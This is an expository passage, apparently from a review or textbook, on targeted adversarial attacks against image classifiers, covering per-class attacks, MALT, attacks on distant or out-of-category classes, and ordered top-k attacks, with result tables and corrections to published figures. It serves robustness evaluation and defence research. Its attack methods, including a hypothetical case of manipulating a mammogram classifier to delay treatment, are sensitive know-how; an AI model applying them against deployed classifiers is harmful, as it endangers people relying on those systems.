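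Schwinn and colleagues don't report the landing ranks of the images that only Jitter breaks, which would help settle this. If most of those images landed on the runner-up, the noise would have improved the search without widening the choice of classes.

### One attack per wrong class

Evaluators can test every wrong class by running a separate targeted attack on each. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call this a MultiTargeted attack. For each wrong class $t$, it maximises $z_t - z_y$, the lead of that class over the true class $y$. Any misclassification still counts as a success, even if the predicted class isn't the target.

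Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with an image that can change in only one direction or its opposite. For the dog photograph, let $\delta$ be the change, which can range from −1 to 1. Suppose cat's lead over dog is $-1 + 0.8\delta$ and truck's is $-1.5 - 1.6\delta$. Cat is the runner-up in the clean photograph, so an untargeted attack that starts there and follows the leading wrong class increases $\delta$ to 1, where cat is still 0.2 behind dog. At $\delta = -1$, truck is 0.1 ahead of dog. A targeted attack on truck finds this error, while an untargeted attack from a random starting point finds it only about 40% of the time.

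They repeated the comparison on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, counting only cases in which an error was possible. Untargeted PGD with two random starts found an error in 96.16% of them. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. With more classes, untargeted PGD also did worst when few of the wrong classes were reachable. Good defences leave few classes reachable, so untargeted tests are least reliable on the most robust networks.

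If the logits change linearly with the image everywhere within the budget, one targeted attack per wrong class always finds an error if one exists. Neural networks in general have no such guarantee, though adversarially trained ones tend to be closer to linear around an image. The table shows accuracy under both kinds of attack, in percent. The networks from Croce and Hein include the one with the largest difference they found.

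| Source | Dataset, $L_\infty$ budget | Network | Untargeted | One attack per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 44.51 | 44.05 |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | TRADES | 53.70 | 53.07 |
| Gowal and colleagues | MNIST, 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues | 88.21 | 88.43 |
| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Kim and Wang | 48.41 | 35.93 |
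| Croce and Hein | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Hendrycks and colleagues | 31.66 | 28.48 |
| Croce and Hein | ImageNet, 4/255 | Engstrom and colleagues | 32.0 | 27.7 |

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same number of steps in total, so their comparison is fairer, and it shows smaller differences. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs with nine targeted ones, using APGD with the DLR loss. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases outside MNIST. On MNIST, untargeted attacks usually did better. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to a network that is far from linear around each image, which makes extra random starts more useful than extra targets.

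The choice of attack can change which defence looks better. Gowal and colleagues tested ImageNet networks trained to resist attacks with random targets, using a perturbation size of 16/255. A network with added layers for removing noise seemed more robust than the same network without them under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack. Earlier tests had shown that the added layers helped against random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the layers reduced the number of classes an attack could reach, so untargeted PGD had more trouble finding the ones that remained.

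### Choosing nine classes out of a thousand

AutoAttack can try every wrong class on CIFAR-10. That would take too much computation on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and far more on ImageNet, which has 1,000. One run of APGD takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the network, so trying every wrong ImageNet class would take almost 200,000 passes per image. Croce and Hein therefore limited AutoAttack's targeted attacks to the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unperturbed image. In effect, this assumes that an attacker who can cause any error can usually do so by targeting one of those nine classes.

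The tests by Gowal and colleagues support this assumption up to a point. Their attack beat untargeted PGD on all three ImageNet networks when it tried only the two highest-ranked wrong classes, and clearly beat it on three of four CIFAR-10 networks. But the nearest class is not always near the top of the ranking, as the distance formula behind DeepFool shows. Melamed and colleagues used that formula to choose AutoAttack's nine targets differently. Their method, MALT, works as follows:

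1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest scores.
2. For each of them, estimate the distance to its boundary with the formula, using the logits and gradients at the unperturbed image.
3. Run targeted APGD on the nine nearest classes in turn, and stop at the first success.

Unlike DeepFool, MALT calculates these distances only once. This works if the gradients stay roughly the same within the budget. Melamed and colleagues found that a linear approximation at the clean image predicted the logits of adversarially trained networks fairly well along the path of an attack. They derived the formula for $L_2$ distance but tested the method with $L_\infty$ budgets, so the $L_\infty$ version might pick better targets.

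On two ImageNet photographs where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting classes that ranked 18th and 52nd. Such cases are rare. On four CIFAR-100 networks at 8/255, MALT lowered accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack, or at most seven of 10,000 images. On five ImageNet networks at 4/255, the difference was 0.02 to 0.06 points, or one to three of 5,000 images. MALT also succeeded on every image that AutoAttack broke.

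The greater benefit is speed. MALT uses at most 1,900 passes per image, while AutoAttack uses up to 9,727 because it also runs three other attacks. In practice, MALT was 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast as AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and about five times as fast on ImageNet.

For these networks and budgets, the confidence ranking is therefore a very good guide to whether an attack can cause any error. Calculating the distance for all ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 left accuracy on one network unchanged at 59.84%. The surviving images may still be vulnerable, since both methods rely heavily on APGD and neither runs a targeted attack on more than nine classes. MALT also stops at its first success, so it doesn't show how many other classes the attacker could have reached.

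### How far robust training narrows the attacker's reach

*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) divides the CIFAR-10 classes into six animals and four vehicles. Bai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, after either ordinary or adversarial training. With adversarial training, untargeted attacks often changed the prediction from one animal to another, but the rate of changes from vehicle to animal fell almost to zero.

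That result concerns the classes where attacks land. Bai and colleagues also tested directly which classes attacks can reach, by aiming them at each of the nine wrong classes. They report that attacks had more difficulty crossing between the groups than staying within one, especially after adversarial training, but they show the success rates only as shades in a chart. The transfer attacks on ImageNet also suggest that adversarial training makes chosen classes harder to reach. Almost none of them reached their target on an adversarially trained network, although the attackers had no access to its gradients.

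Bai and colleagues link the effect to the network's weights. They removed the non-linear parts of the network, such as its activation functions, which left one weight vector per class. After adversarial training, the vectors of two animals or two vehicles pointed in similar directions, while those of an animal and a vehicle pointed in nearly opposite ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because by the distance formula, opposite vectors make a logit gap close faster. Vehicles can be further from an animal image than other animals are only if the increase in the logit gap more than offsets that faster closing.

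The separation is also less complete for some classes. Tian and colleagues list a TRADES-trained network's predictions for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set, before and after an untargeted 20-step PGD attack with rescaled logits.

| Predicted class | No attack | Share of errors | Under attack | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | | 262 | |
| Dog | 88 | 30% | 254 | 34% |
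| Frog | 64 | 22% | 139 | 19% |
| Deer | 38 | 13% | 113 | 15% |
| Bird | 43 | 15% | 82 | 11% |
| Horse | 15 | 5% | 53 | 7% |
| The four vehicles | 42 | 14% | 97 | 13% |

The network classified almost a tenth of the attacked cats as vehicles, though it already mistook 42 cats for vehicles without an attack. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would have put 44% of the errors among the vehicles. The attack more than doubled the number of errors but hardly changed how they were divided among the classes, so for cats, at least, the network's ordinary mistakes predict quite well which classes attacked images end up in.

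Tian and colleagues found similar pairs and groups on all six datasets they tested, including CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number images in which 6 and 8 were often confused. Making one class in a pair more robust can also make the other less robust. When they trained with less weight on keeping answers stable for dogs, accuracy on attacked cat images rose from 26.2% to 33.6%, but accuracy on attacked dog images fell from 43.0% to 34.1%.

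Tian and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring reach. An attack made one adversarially trained network classify 200 cat images as dogs. They removed all the dogs from the training data, trained the network again and repeated the attack. The retrained network still classified 119 of the 200 images as cats. Dog may have been the only class within reach for these images, though a network that has never seen a dog may also recognise cats more easily. The network misclassified the other 81, so at least some of them probably had another class within reach from the start, which the original attack's results didn't show.

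## Attacks that aim at distant classes

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, so it can't show whether a white-box attacker could also make a network classify a dog as an airliner. To find out, researchers had to target distant classes, which they chose by rank, by the perturbation needed, by broad category or by the meaning of the class name. These methods often identify different classes as distant.

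### The least likely class and the hardest class

Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the class the network ranked last because it is usually very unlike the true class. Untargeted attacks on ImageNet often caused mistakes they considered uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Their attack was a targeted form of iterated FGSM that changed each colour value by 1, on a scale of 0 to 255, at each iteration. They tested it on Inception-v3, whose accuracy on the unperturbed samples was between 73% and 82%. The table gives its accuracy under attack, in percent.

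| Budget | Untargeted | Aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 28.4 | 20.6 |
| 4/255 | 12.7 | 9.8 |
| 8/255 | 26.5 | 0.0 |
| 16/255 | 28.4 | 1.0 |

Aiming at the most distant class caused more errors than aiming at no particular class. This is odd because every success of the targeted attack would also count as an untargeted success. One possible reason is that the untargeted gradient becomes too small to compute accurately when the network is very confident. Each figure comes from a separate sample of only 102 images, but the differences at 8/255 and 16/255 are far too large to be due to chance. The figures count errors of any kind, so they don't show how often the network predicted the least likely class.

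These perturbations were also fragile. Kurakin and colleagues printed the attacked images, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. With perturbations of up to 16/255, printing and photographing undid 72% of the successful attacks on the least likely class, compared with 40% for untargeted iterated FGSM and 12.5% for the single-step version. They suggest that iterated attacks rely on subtler patterns, which are easily lost when the image is photographed.

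Carlini and Wagner measured how large a perturbation an attack needs to reach each kind of target class. For each CIFAR-10 image, they attacked all nine wrong classes and recorded the easiest, the hardest and a random one. For ImageNet, they approximated the easiest and hardest by trying 100 random classes, although they labeled these columns "untargeted" and "least likely". The $L_\infty$ sizes below are in units of 1/255.

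| Dataset and norm | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, $L_2$ | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

All these attacks succeeded on all 1,000 images tested. In $L_2$, the hardest class needed a perturbation three times as large as the easiest on CIFAR-10 and seven times as large on ImageNet. The true CIFAR-10 ratio is probably smaller, because the network was right only 80% of the time and an image it already misclassifies needs no change for the easiest class. Even the hardest ImageNet perturbations were tiny. Inception-v3 takes 268,203 colour values, and an $L_2$ length of 2.22 spread evenly over them changes each by about one step out of 255.

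Carlini and Wagner say they can give an ImageNet image any label by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one step (1/255). Their results support this only for the easiest class, since a random class needed 1.5 steps on average. All the averages are still far below the usual budget of 8/255.

A weaker attack would have made distant classes seem out of reach. On the same ImageNet images, FGSM always caused a misclassification, but it reached a random target class only 2% of the time and never reached the hardest one. Iterated FGSM reached the hardest class 98% of the time.

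### Errors inside and outside the true category

An attacker may want to cause a serious error without caring which class the classifier predicts. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) count an error as serious if the predicted class is outside the true class's broad category. For CIFAR-10, the categories are again the six animals and the four vehicles. CIFAR-100 has 20 categories, such as trees, fish and people, with five classes in each.

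The chance of staying in the category by accident depends on the size of the categories. An animal in CIFAR-10 has five other animals among its nine wrong classes, and a vehicle has three other vehicles. For a random wrong class, the shares are

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \frac{6 \cdot \frac{5}{9} + 4 \cdot \frac{3}{9}}{10} = 46.7\% \qquad\qquad \text{CIFAR-100: } \frac{4}{99} = 4.0\%$$

Ma and colleagues compare their results with 50% and 5% instead, which are the shares for a category drawn at random. They ran 20 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255 and report these percentages of errors that stayed in the true category:

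| Dataset | Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | Random wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.46 | 83.75 | 77.39 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Untargeted PGD | 80.00 | 75.56 | 77.14 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 33.71 | 35.57 | 34.84 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Untargeted PGD | 36.80 | 39.06 | 38.22 | 4.0 |

The 80.00% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is only 1.7 times the chance rate, while the 36.80% for CIFAR-100 is nine times the chance rate. Errors therefore favor similar classes more strongly on CIFAR-100, although fewer of them stay in the category. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error caused by untargeted PGD is about as likely to leave the category as an error the network makes without an attack.

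For CIFAR-100, other figures in the same paper contradict this. Ma and colleagues also list how often each network got the class right and how often it got at least the category right, from which the share follows:

$$\text{share in category} = \frac{\text{category accuracy} - \text{class accuracy}}{100\% - \text{class accuracy}}$$

Under attack, the ordinary CIFAR-100 network had a class accuracy of 0.01% and a category accuracy of 24.89%, so 24.9% of its errors stayed in the correct category, not the printed 36.80%. Without an attack, the same calculation gives 34.9%. For the adversarially trained network, the share falls from 27.0% without an attack to 20.9% with one. On CIFAR-10, the calculated shares are within 1.5 points of the printed ones. If the accuracies are right, attacks on CIFAR-100 do make the average error more serious.

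Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, provide some independent support for the accuracies. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with and without adversarial training, and the adversarially trained network made more serious errors, both on clean images and under strong untargeted attacks. They used a different budget, in $L_2$, so this isn't an exact replication. The shares calculated from the accuracies show the same difference, but the printed shares show the reverse.

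The researchers had expected adversarial training to make errors milder, since it should stop a network from relying on faint patterns that people can't see. They suggest that those patterns may carry information about which classes are related. They trained one network first on images perturbed toward related classes and then on ordinary images. It made the mildest errors under strong attack, but they tested it only with untargeted attacks.

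### Trying every class outside the category

Ma and colleagues tested reach directly. For an image of a dog, their attack works as follows:

1. Pick a class outside the true category, such as truck.
2. Start from a random point within the budget and take 20 steps of PGD towards that class.
3. Stop if the network now predicts the chosen class. Otherwise, pick the next class outside the category.
4. Give up when no classes are left.

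A CIFAR-10 animal has four target classes outside its category, a CIFAR-10 vehicle has six, and any CIFAR-100 image has 95. Ma and colleagues call this a worst-case attack, meaning the worst case for the defender. The attack succeeds as soon as it reaches the easiest of these classes, whereas Carlini and Wagner use "worst case" to mean nearly the opposite, the target that is hardest for the attacker.

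The table shows how often the networks kept the image in the right category, in percent, with a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Untargeted PGD | Every outside class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.93 | 79.73 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 97.49 | 87.40 | 72.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 95.69 | 88.15 | 79.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 82.57 | 24.89 | 0.00 |
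| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 69.81 | 37.80 | 24.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 67.67 | 41.47 | 30.00 |

The three CIFAR-10 networks had similar landing statistics but differed greatly in how often a targeted attack could reach a distant class. Under untargeted PGD, between 76% and 80% of each network's errors stayed within the image's original category, animal or vehicle. The targeted attack moved the prediction to the other category for every image on the ordinary network, 28% of images on the adversarially trained one and 20% on the one trained with TRADES.

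The adversarially trained network also shows how much an untargeted test can miss on a robust model. Untargeted PGD caused an error on 52% of the CIFAR-10 images, and about a quarter of those errors were between animals and vehicles. The targeted attack caused that kind of error on 28% of all images, so roughly half the images that could be misclassified at all could be moved into the other category. In untargeted tests by Bai and colleagues, vehicles almost never became animals on such a network, but an attacker who aims for that error may succeed more often than their result suggests.

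On CIFAR-100, the attacker could move 75% of images out of their category, nearly as many as the 79% it could get misclassified at all. This goal is much easier than on CIFAR-10 because 95 classes lie outside each category. Even a fox misclassified as a wolf counts as a success, since CIFAR-100 puts foxes in medium-sized mammals and wolves in large carnivores.

The targeted attack uses up to 95 times as many steps as the untargeted one on CIFAR-100, so the comparison is uneven. But more steps alone don't explain the difference. Extending untargeted PGD from 20 to 200 steps lowered the adversarially trained network's category accuracy only from 37.80% to 37.02%. (The paper also prints identical untargeted results for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The 4/255 column is probably the copy, because the figures agree with the longer runs at 8/255.)

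### Defences that only looked better

A network can score well under untargeted attacks and badly under attacks on distant classes. Ma and colleagues found a striking example when they added a penalty for leaving the category to adversarial training. The loss became

$$L = -\ln p_y - \ln \sum_{j \in \text{category of } y} p_j$$

On a small CIFAR-10 network, the training penalty, which was meant to prevent errors outside the true category, raised category accuracy under untargeted PGD from 84.11% to 87.4%. But when the attack tried every class outside the category as a target, category accuracy was 22.34% with the penalty and 77.44% without it.

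A network trained on CIFAR-100 with attacks aimed outside the category showed a smaller reversal. Its category accuracy was 41.30% under untargeted PGD, compared with 37.80% after ordinary adversarial training, but only 22.10% under the targeted attack, compared with 24.60%. The second difference could be chance, because the targeted attack takes so long on CIFAR-100 that it was run on only 1,000 images.

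Their own defence, HAR, uses one network to choose the category and a separate network for each category to choose the class within it. The final score is the product of the two probabilities, so an image of a dog that gets 0.9 for "animal" and 0.8 for "dog among animals" scores 0.72 for "dog". Each network has its own adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10, HAR raised category accuracy under the targeted attack from 72.00% to 79.52%. With TRADES, the gain was 1.47 points. On CIFAR-100, the gain in the longest attack was 0.4 points, or four images out of 1,000, and with TRADES it was one image, though Ma and colleagues call the improvement significant. HAR also lowered ordinary class accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.62% to 48.53%.

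Those small gains may disappear under a better attack. An attacker can also target only the network that picks the category. On HAR without adversarial training, this reduced category accuracy to zero, while attacking all the networks together left it at 3.30%. With adversarial training, the joint attack was stronger, but the two attacks may well succeed on different images. Ma and colleagues don't report how many images withstand both.

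### Severity on a tree of species

With only two levels, every error outside the category counts the same. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) uses more levels. Its dataset, iNaturalist-H, has photographs of 1,010 species arranged in a tree by genus, family, order, class, phylum and kingdom. The severity of an error is the height in the tree at which the true and predicted species first share a group. Confusing two species of the same genus scores 1, two genera of the same family 2, and a plant with an animal 7. Based on the group sizes in the paper, a wrong species picked at random would score about 5.5 on average.

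They designed three attacks, all using the steps of PGD with a different loss:

- The lower attack (LHA) considers only species within a chosen distance of the true one.
- The greater attack (GHA) considers only the true species and those at or beyond a chosen distance.
- The node-based attack (NHA) treats each group at a chosen height as one class and scores it by its highest-scoring species.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for truck. If GHA leaves out the other animals, its loss contains only dog and truck, so the attack lowers dog's score and raises truck's. Nothing in the loss lowers cat's score, so cat may overtake dog before truck does. NHA compares the highest-scoring animal with the highest-scoring vehicle. If cat overtakes dog, the attack starts lowering cat's score instead, and continues until a vehicle leads.

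Jeanneret and colleagues tested adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. Their tables average severity over all errors, including images the network got wrong without an attack. At a budget of 4/255, such images made up almost four fifths of the errors under PGD. Subtracting them gives the severity of the errors the attack added, shown in the last column here.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers lost (points) | Severity of the new errors |
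|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.40 | | |
| PGD | 12.33 | 19.1 | 3.2 |
| LHA, same genus | 14.64 | 16.8 | 2.0 |
| GHA, other phyla | 18.42 | 13.0 | 4.0 |
| NHA, order | 16.39 | 15.0 | 4.3 |
| NHA, kingdom | 23.12 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The attacks aimed at distant species caused fewer but more severe errors. Jeanneret and colleagues report that successful NHA attacks were 0.86 to 1.67 points more severe than successful PGD attacks, which agrees with the calculated values. Total damage, measured roughly as the lost answers multiplied by the severity, is 60 for PGD, 65 for NHA aimed at the order and 38 for NHA aimed at the kingdom. An attacker who aims at too distant a class can therefore do less harm overall.

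Even the kingdom-level attack produced milder errors than choosing a wrong species at random would. But each of these attacks is a single run of 50 steps, and none tries the distant species one by one. The attack by Ma and colleagues, adapted to this tree, might reach considerably more of those species.

Jeanneret and colleagues also tried to make errors milder through training. Their method, CHAT, first trains the network to tell the largest groups apart and then moves down the tree level by level. Each new group starts with a copy of the weights from the group above it. According to the paper, CHAT raised accuracy under attack by 1.85 points and lowered severity by 0.17 on average.

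The reduction in severity appears to come mostly from errors on clean images. At 4/255, CHAT lowered the severity of those errors from 3.21 to 3.04. When they are subtracted as before, the errors that PGD added have a severity between 3.1 and 3.2 with either kind of training. For the kingdom-level attack, the figures are 4.6 and 4.7. At 8/255, the severity of errors added by PGD also stayed about the same. CHAT made the network somewhat more accurate, but there is little sign that it made the errors caused by successful attacks less severe.

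### Targets chosen by name

The least likely class differs between images and between networks, and it may also depend on what else is in the picture. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, wanted fixed targets so that they could compare networks fairly. For each ImageNet class, they chose the classes with the most and the least similar names. They measured similarity in four ways, using WordNet, the language models BERT and TinyLLaMA, and CLIP, a model trained on images and text together.

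They aimed five attacks at these targets on three ImageNet networks. Depending on the similarity measure, the attacks reached the most similar class 46% to 56% of the time and the least similar class 39% to 44% of the time. These are averages, and not every attack failed on distant classes more often than it succeeded. The table gives the success rates for targets chosen with CLIP, averaged over the three networks.

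| Attack | Most similar class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | under 1% |
| CW | 34% | 4% |
| SPSA | 26% | under 1% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 98% | 92% |
| PGD | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Average | 55% | 39% |

SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of computing it. PGD reached both kinds of target on almost every image. The average is low because three other attacks hardly ever reached the distant class. An attacker would use PGD, so the average understates what an attacker can do. Filus and Cruz-Duarte also say that the choice of target hardly matters for PGD, but they don't state a perturbation budget, so the result can't be compared directly with tests at 8/255.

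The CW result is suspiciously weak, since the attack reached the hardest ImageNet targets on every image in Carlini and Wagner's own experiments. CW relies on a long search for the right balance between success and the size of the perturbation, and the later test may have cut that search short. In that test, CW hardly ever changed a label without also reaching the target, as one would expect if the attack usually stopped before crossing any decision boundary. FGSM, by contrast, changed the label on about nine images in ten, but almost never to the distant class it was aimed at.

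The printed formula for targeted success has a small but confusing mistake. It counts the images whose new label differs from the target:

$$\text{TSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}_i^{\text{target}} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\text{post}}\big)$$

The sign should be $=$, since the formula as printed gives the failure rate. The reported numbers are evidently success rates, because otherwise FGSM would be nearly perfect at reaching distant classes and PGD would be useless.

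A class with a very different name also isn't necessarily distant for the network. Filus and Cruz-Duarte measured how far each new label was from the true class in the network's order of similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. When attacks targeted the classes with the least similar names, the highest average for any combination of attack and network was between 0.49 and 0.57, depending on the similarity measure. A class picked at random would average about 0.5, so these targets were little or no farther from the true class than random ones. Picking targets by name makes tests repeatable, but it doesn't find the classes that are hardest to reach.

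### The cost of near and distant errors

Whether a distant error is worse depends on what happens next. Abreu and colleagues describe a household robot that mistakes an object for a plate and puts it in the dishwasher. Its owner will probably forgive the mistake if the object is a place mat, but not if it is a phone. If $e$ is the error rate, $q$ the share of errors that are distant, and $c_n$ and $c_d$ the costs of a near and a distant error, the expected harm per image is

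$$H = e\,\big[(1-q)\,c_n + q\,c_d\big]$$

Suppose two attackers target the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that Ma and colleagues tested, and both cause errors on the same 52.35% of images. One attacker wants any error. The other first tries every class outside the true class's category and settles for an error within it if that fails. The costs are invented.

| Attacker | Near errors | Distant errors | Harm if both cost 1 | Harm if near costs 1, distant 20 | Harm if near costs 20, distant 1 |
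|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants any error | 39.75% | 12.60% | 0.52 | 2.92 | 8.08 |
| Tries distant classes first | 24.35% | 28.00% | 0.52 | 5.84 | 5.15 |

The error rate is the same in both rows, but the second attacker does twice as much harm when distant errors are more harmful. The attacker who accepts any error does more harm in the last column, which is for a system like the snake app, where confusing two similar classes is the dangerous mistake.

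## Attacks on the whole list of top classes

An attack can make a classifier predict "truck" for a photograph of a dog and still leave "dog" in second place, where someone who reads the top five will find it. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with several methods and recorded where the true class ranked afterwards. The CW attack aimed at a chosen class, with nine values of its constant $c$ and either 30 or 1,000 steps for each. The other attacks were untargeted.

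| Attack | Success (%) | True class still in top 5 (%) | Still in top 100 (%) | Average rank of true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW, 9 × 30 steps | 99.9 | 50.5 | 95.1 | 20.4 |
| CW, 9 × 1,000 steps | 100 | 87.0 | 100 | 2.6 |
| FGSM | 80.7 | 37.8 | 89.2 | 44.2 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 100 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 306.5 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 1.9 | 32.3 | 404.4 |

The longer CW search succeeded on every photograph and left the true class in the top five for 87% of them. Like DeepFool on Places365, it stops close to the boundary it has crossed. PGD pushes the true class much further down the ranking, but with far larger perturbations. In the same paper's targeted tests, the average $L_2$ length of the perturbations was about 14 for PGD and 0.5 for CW.

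(The average rank of 2.6 doesn't fit the rest of its row. The shares that Zhang and Wu give for the top 3, 5, 10 and 50 imply an average of at least 3.1. They probably counted ranks from 0.)

If the CW targets were random, as in the paper's main tests, the attack typically moved the prediction to a class ranked around 500th in the classifier's original ranking. An attack can therefore move a photograph's prediction to a very distant class while the true class stays on the list of top classes.

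### Three goals for one photograph

Suppose a classifier with five classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 5 for dog, 4 for cat, 3 for horse, 1 for truck and 0 for ship. An attacker targeting the top two places might want to remove dog from them, fill them with a chosen pair of classes, or fill them with a chosen pair in a chosen order. The table compares these goals with only taking first place from dog. The last column gives the Euclidean length of the smallest change to the five logits that brings the ranking to the verge of meeting the goal.

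| Goal | A ranking that meets it | Orders that meet it, of 120 | Smallest logit change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog loses first place | cat, dog, horse, truck, ship | 96 | 0.71 |
| Dog leaves the top two | cat, horse, dog, truck, ship | 72 | 1.41 |
| Truck and ship fill the top two | truck, ship, dog, cat, horse | 12 | 4.15 |
| Ship first, truck second | ship, truck, dog, cat, horse | 6 | 4.15 |

Forcing a chosen order of all five classes takes barely more change to the logits than forcing the chosen pair. After a change of 4.15, all five logits equal 2.6, and a tiny further change produces any of the 120 orders. Most of the change goes into raising truck and ship to the level of the animals. In a real network, forcing the order can take a larger change, because the attacker changes pixels, and changing a pixel to raise one class's logit usually changes the others too.

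*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) explains why an attacker would care about the order, using a hypothetical program that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment could replace "very high" with the list "moderate, low, minimal". A list such as "low, very high, minimal" would look odd and might alert a doctor. This is a reasonable argument for ordered attacks, but the experiments below mostly use random lists of unrelated objects, so they don't test whether anyone would notice.

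### The cost of leaving the top k

An attacker needs only one other class to overtake the true class to take first place from it, but pushing it out of the top $k$ requires a single perturbation that puts $k$ other classes above it. Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets pursued this goal in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which extends DeepFool from the first place to the top $k$, according to *GSBA$^K$*.

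For a linear classifier, the distances $d_j$ that DeepFool uses give a lower limit on the length of a perturbation that moves $k$ classes above the true class. Moving class $j$ above the true class takes a perturbation at least $d_j$ long. At least one of the $k$ classes is as far away as the $k$-th nearest, so the perturbation can't be shorter than the $k$-th smallest distance. It usually has to be longer, because the shortest paths to the different class boundaries run in different directions.

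Take the Samoyed photograph, with logit gaps of 2.96 to Arctic fox, 3.00 to white wolf, 5.06 to Pomeranian and 5.25 to Great Pyrenees. Assume that the gradients of the logits are at right angles and equally long, scaled so that the difference between any two has length 1. The shortest perturbations are then:

| Samoyed falls to | Classes that must overtake it | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
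| 2nd | 1 | 2.96 |
| 3rd | 2 | 3.44 |
| 4th | 3 | 5.10 |
| 5th | 4 | 5.96 |

Moving Samoyed down to fifth place takes a perturbation about twice as large as moving it to second. Lowering Samoyed's own score helps all four other classes overtake it at once, so the perturbation is smaller than it would be if each class needed a separate change. If the four difference vectors were at right angles, this overlap would disappear and fifth place would require a perturbation of size 8.42.

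### From a list to a set of inequalities

An ordered list translates directly into inequalities between logits. For "ship first, truck second" they are

$$z_{\text{ship}} > z_{\text{truck}}, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} > z_{\text{dog}}, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} > z_{\text{cat}}, \qquad z_{\text{truck}} > z_{\text{horse}}$$

Fixing the complete order of $C$ classes takes $C-1$ inequalities between logits, or 999 on ImageNet. The attacker can change the image's 150,528 colour values to satisfy them. If the gradients of the 999 logit gaps are independent, then to a first approximation every order can be produced by some perturbation, and the open question is how large it must be. In some networks, the last layer limits the possible orders more strictly. The vision transformer ViT-B computes its 1,000 logits from only 768 features, so it can't produce some complete orders for any image. But 768 features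 still leave plenty of freedom to order a list of 20 or 30 classes.

Zhang and Wu tried two ways of turning the inequalities into a loss. One extends the CW loss to targets $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\Big(0,\; \max_{j \notin \{t_1,\dots,t_i\}} z_j - z_{t_i}\Big)$$

For the dog photograph, ship is 5 below the top class and truck is 4 below it, so the loss starts at 9. It reaches zero when both target classes are in their intended positions.

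The other method, adversarial distillation, adapts distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's probabilities. The attacker chooses the desired probabilities and changes the image until the network produces them. For a list of five classes, the desired logits are 10, 9.7, 9.4, 9.1 and 8.8. Every other class gets a logit between about −1 and 1, higher if its name resembles the names of the targets. If the others all got 0, the five targets would have probabilities of 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%, and the other 995 classes would share 1.5%. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

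Zhang and Wu tested both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with white-box access. The table shows the results for ordered lists of five classes on ResNet-50. With the long search, both succeeded every time, so the useful comparison is between the lengths of their perturbations.

| Five targets | Extended CW, 9 × 30 steps: success (%) | Distillation, 9 × 30 steps: success (%) | Extended CW, 9 × 1,000 steps: $L_2$ | Distillation, 9 × 1,000 steps: $L_2$ |
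|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked wrong classes | 93.0 | 99.9 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Random | 29.3 | 80.7 | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| Lowest-ranked | 13.4 | 68.6 | 2.25 | 1.47 |

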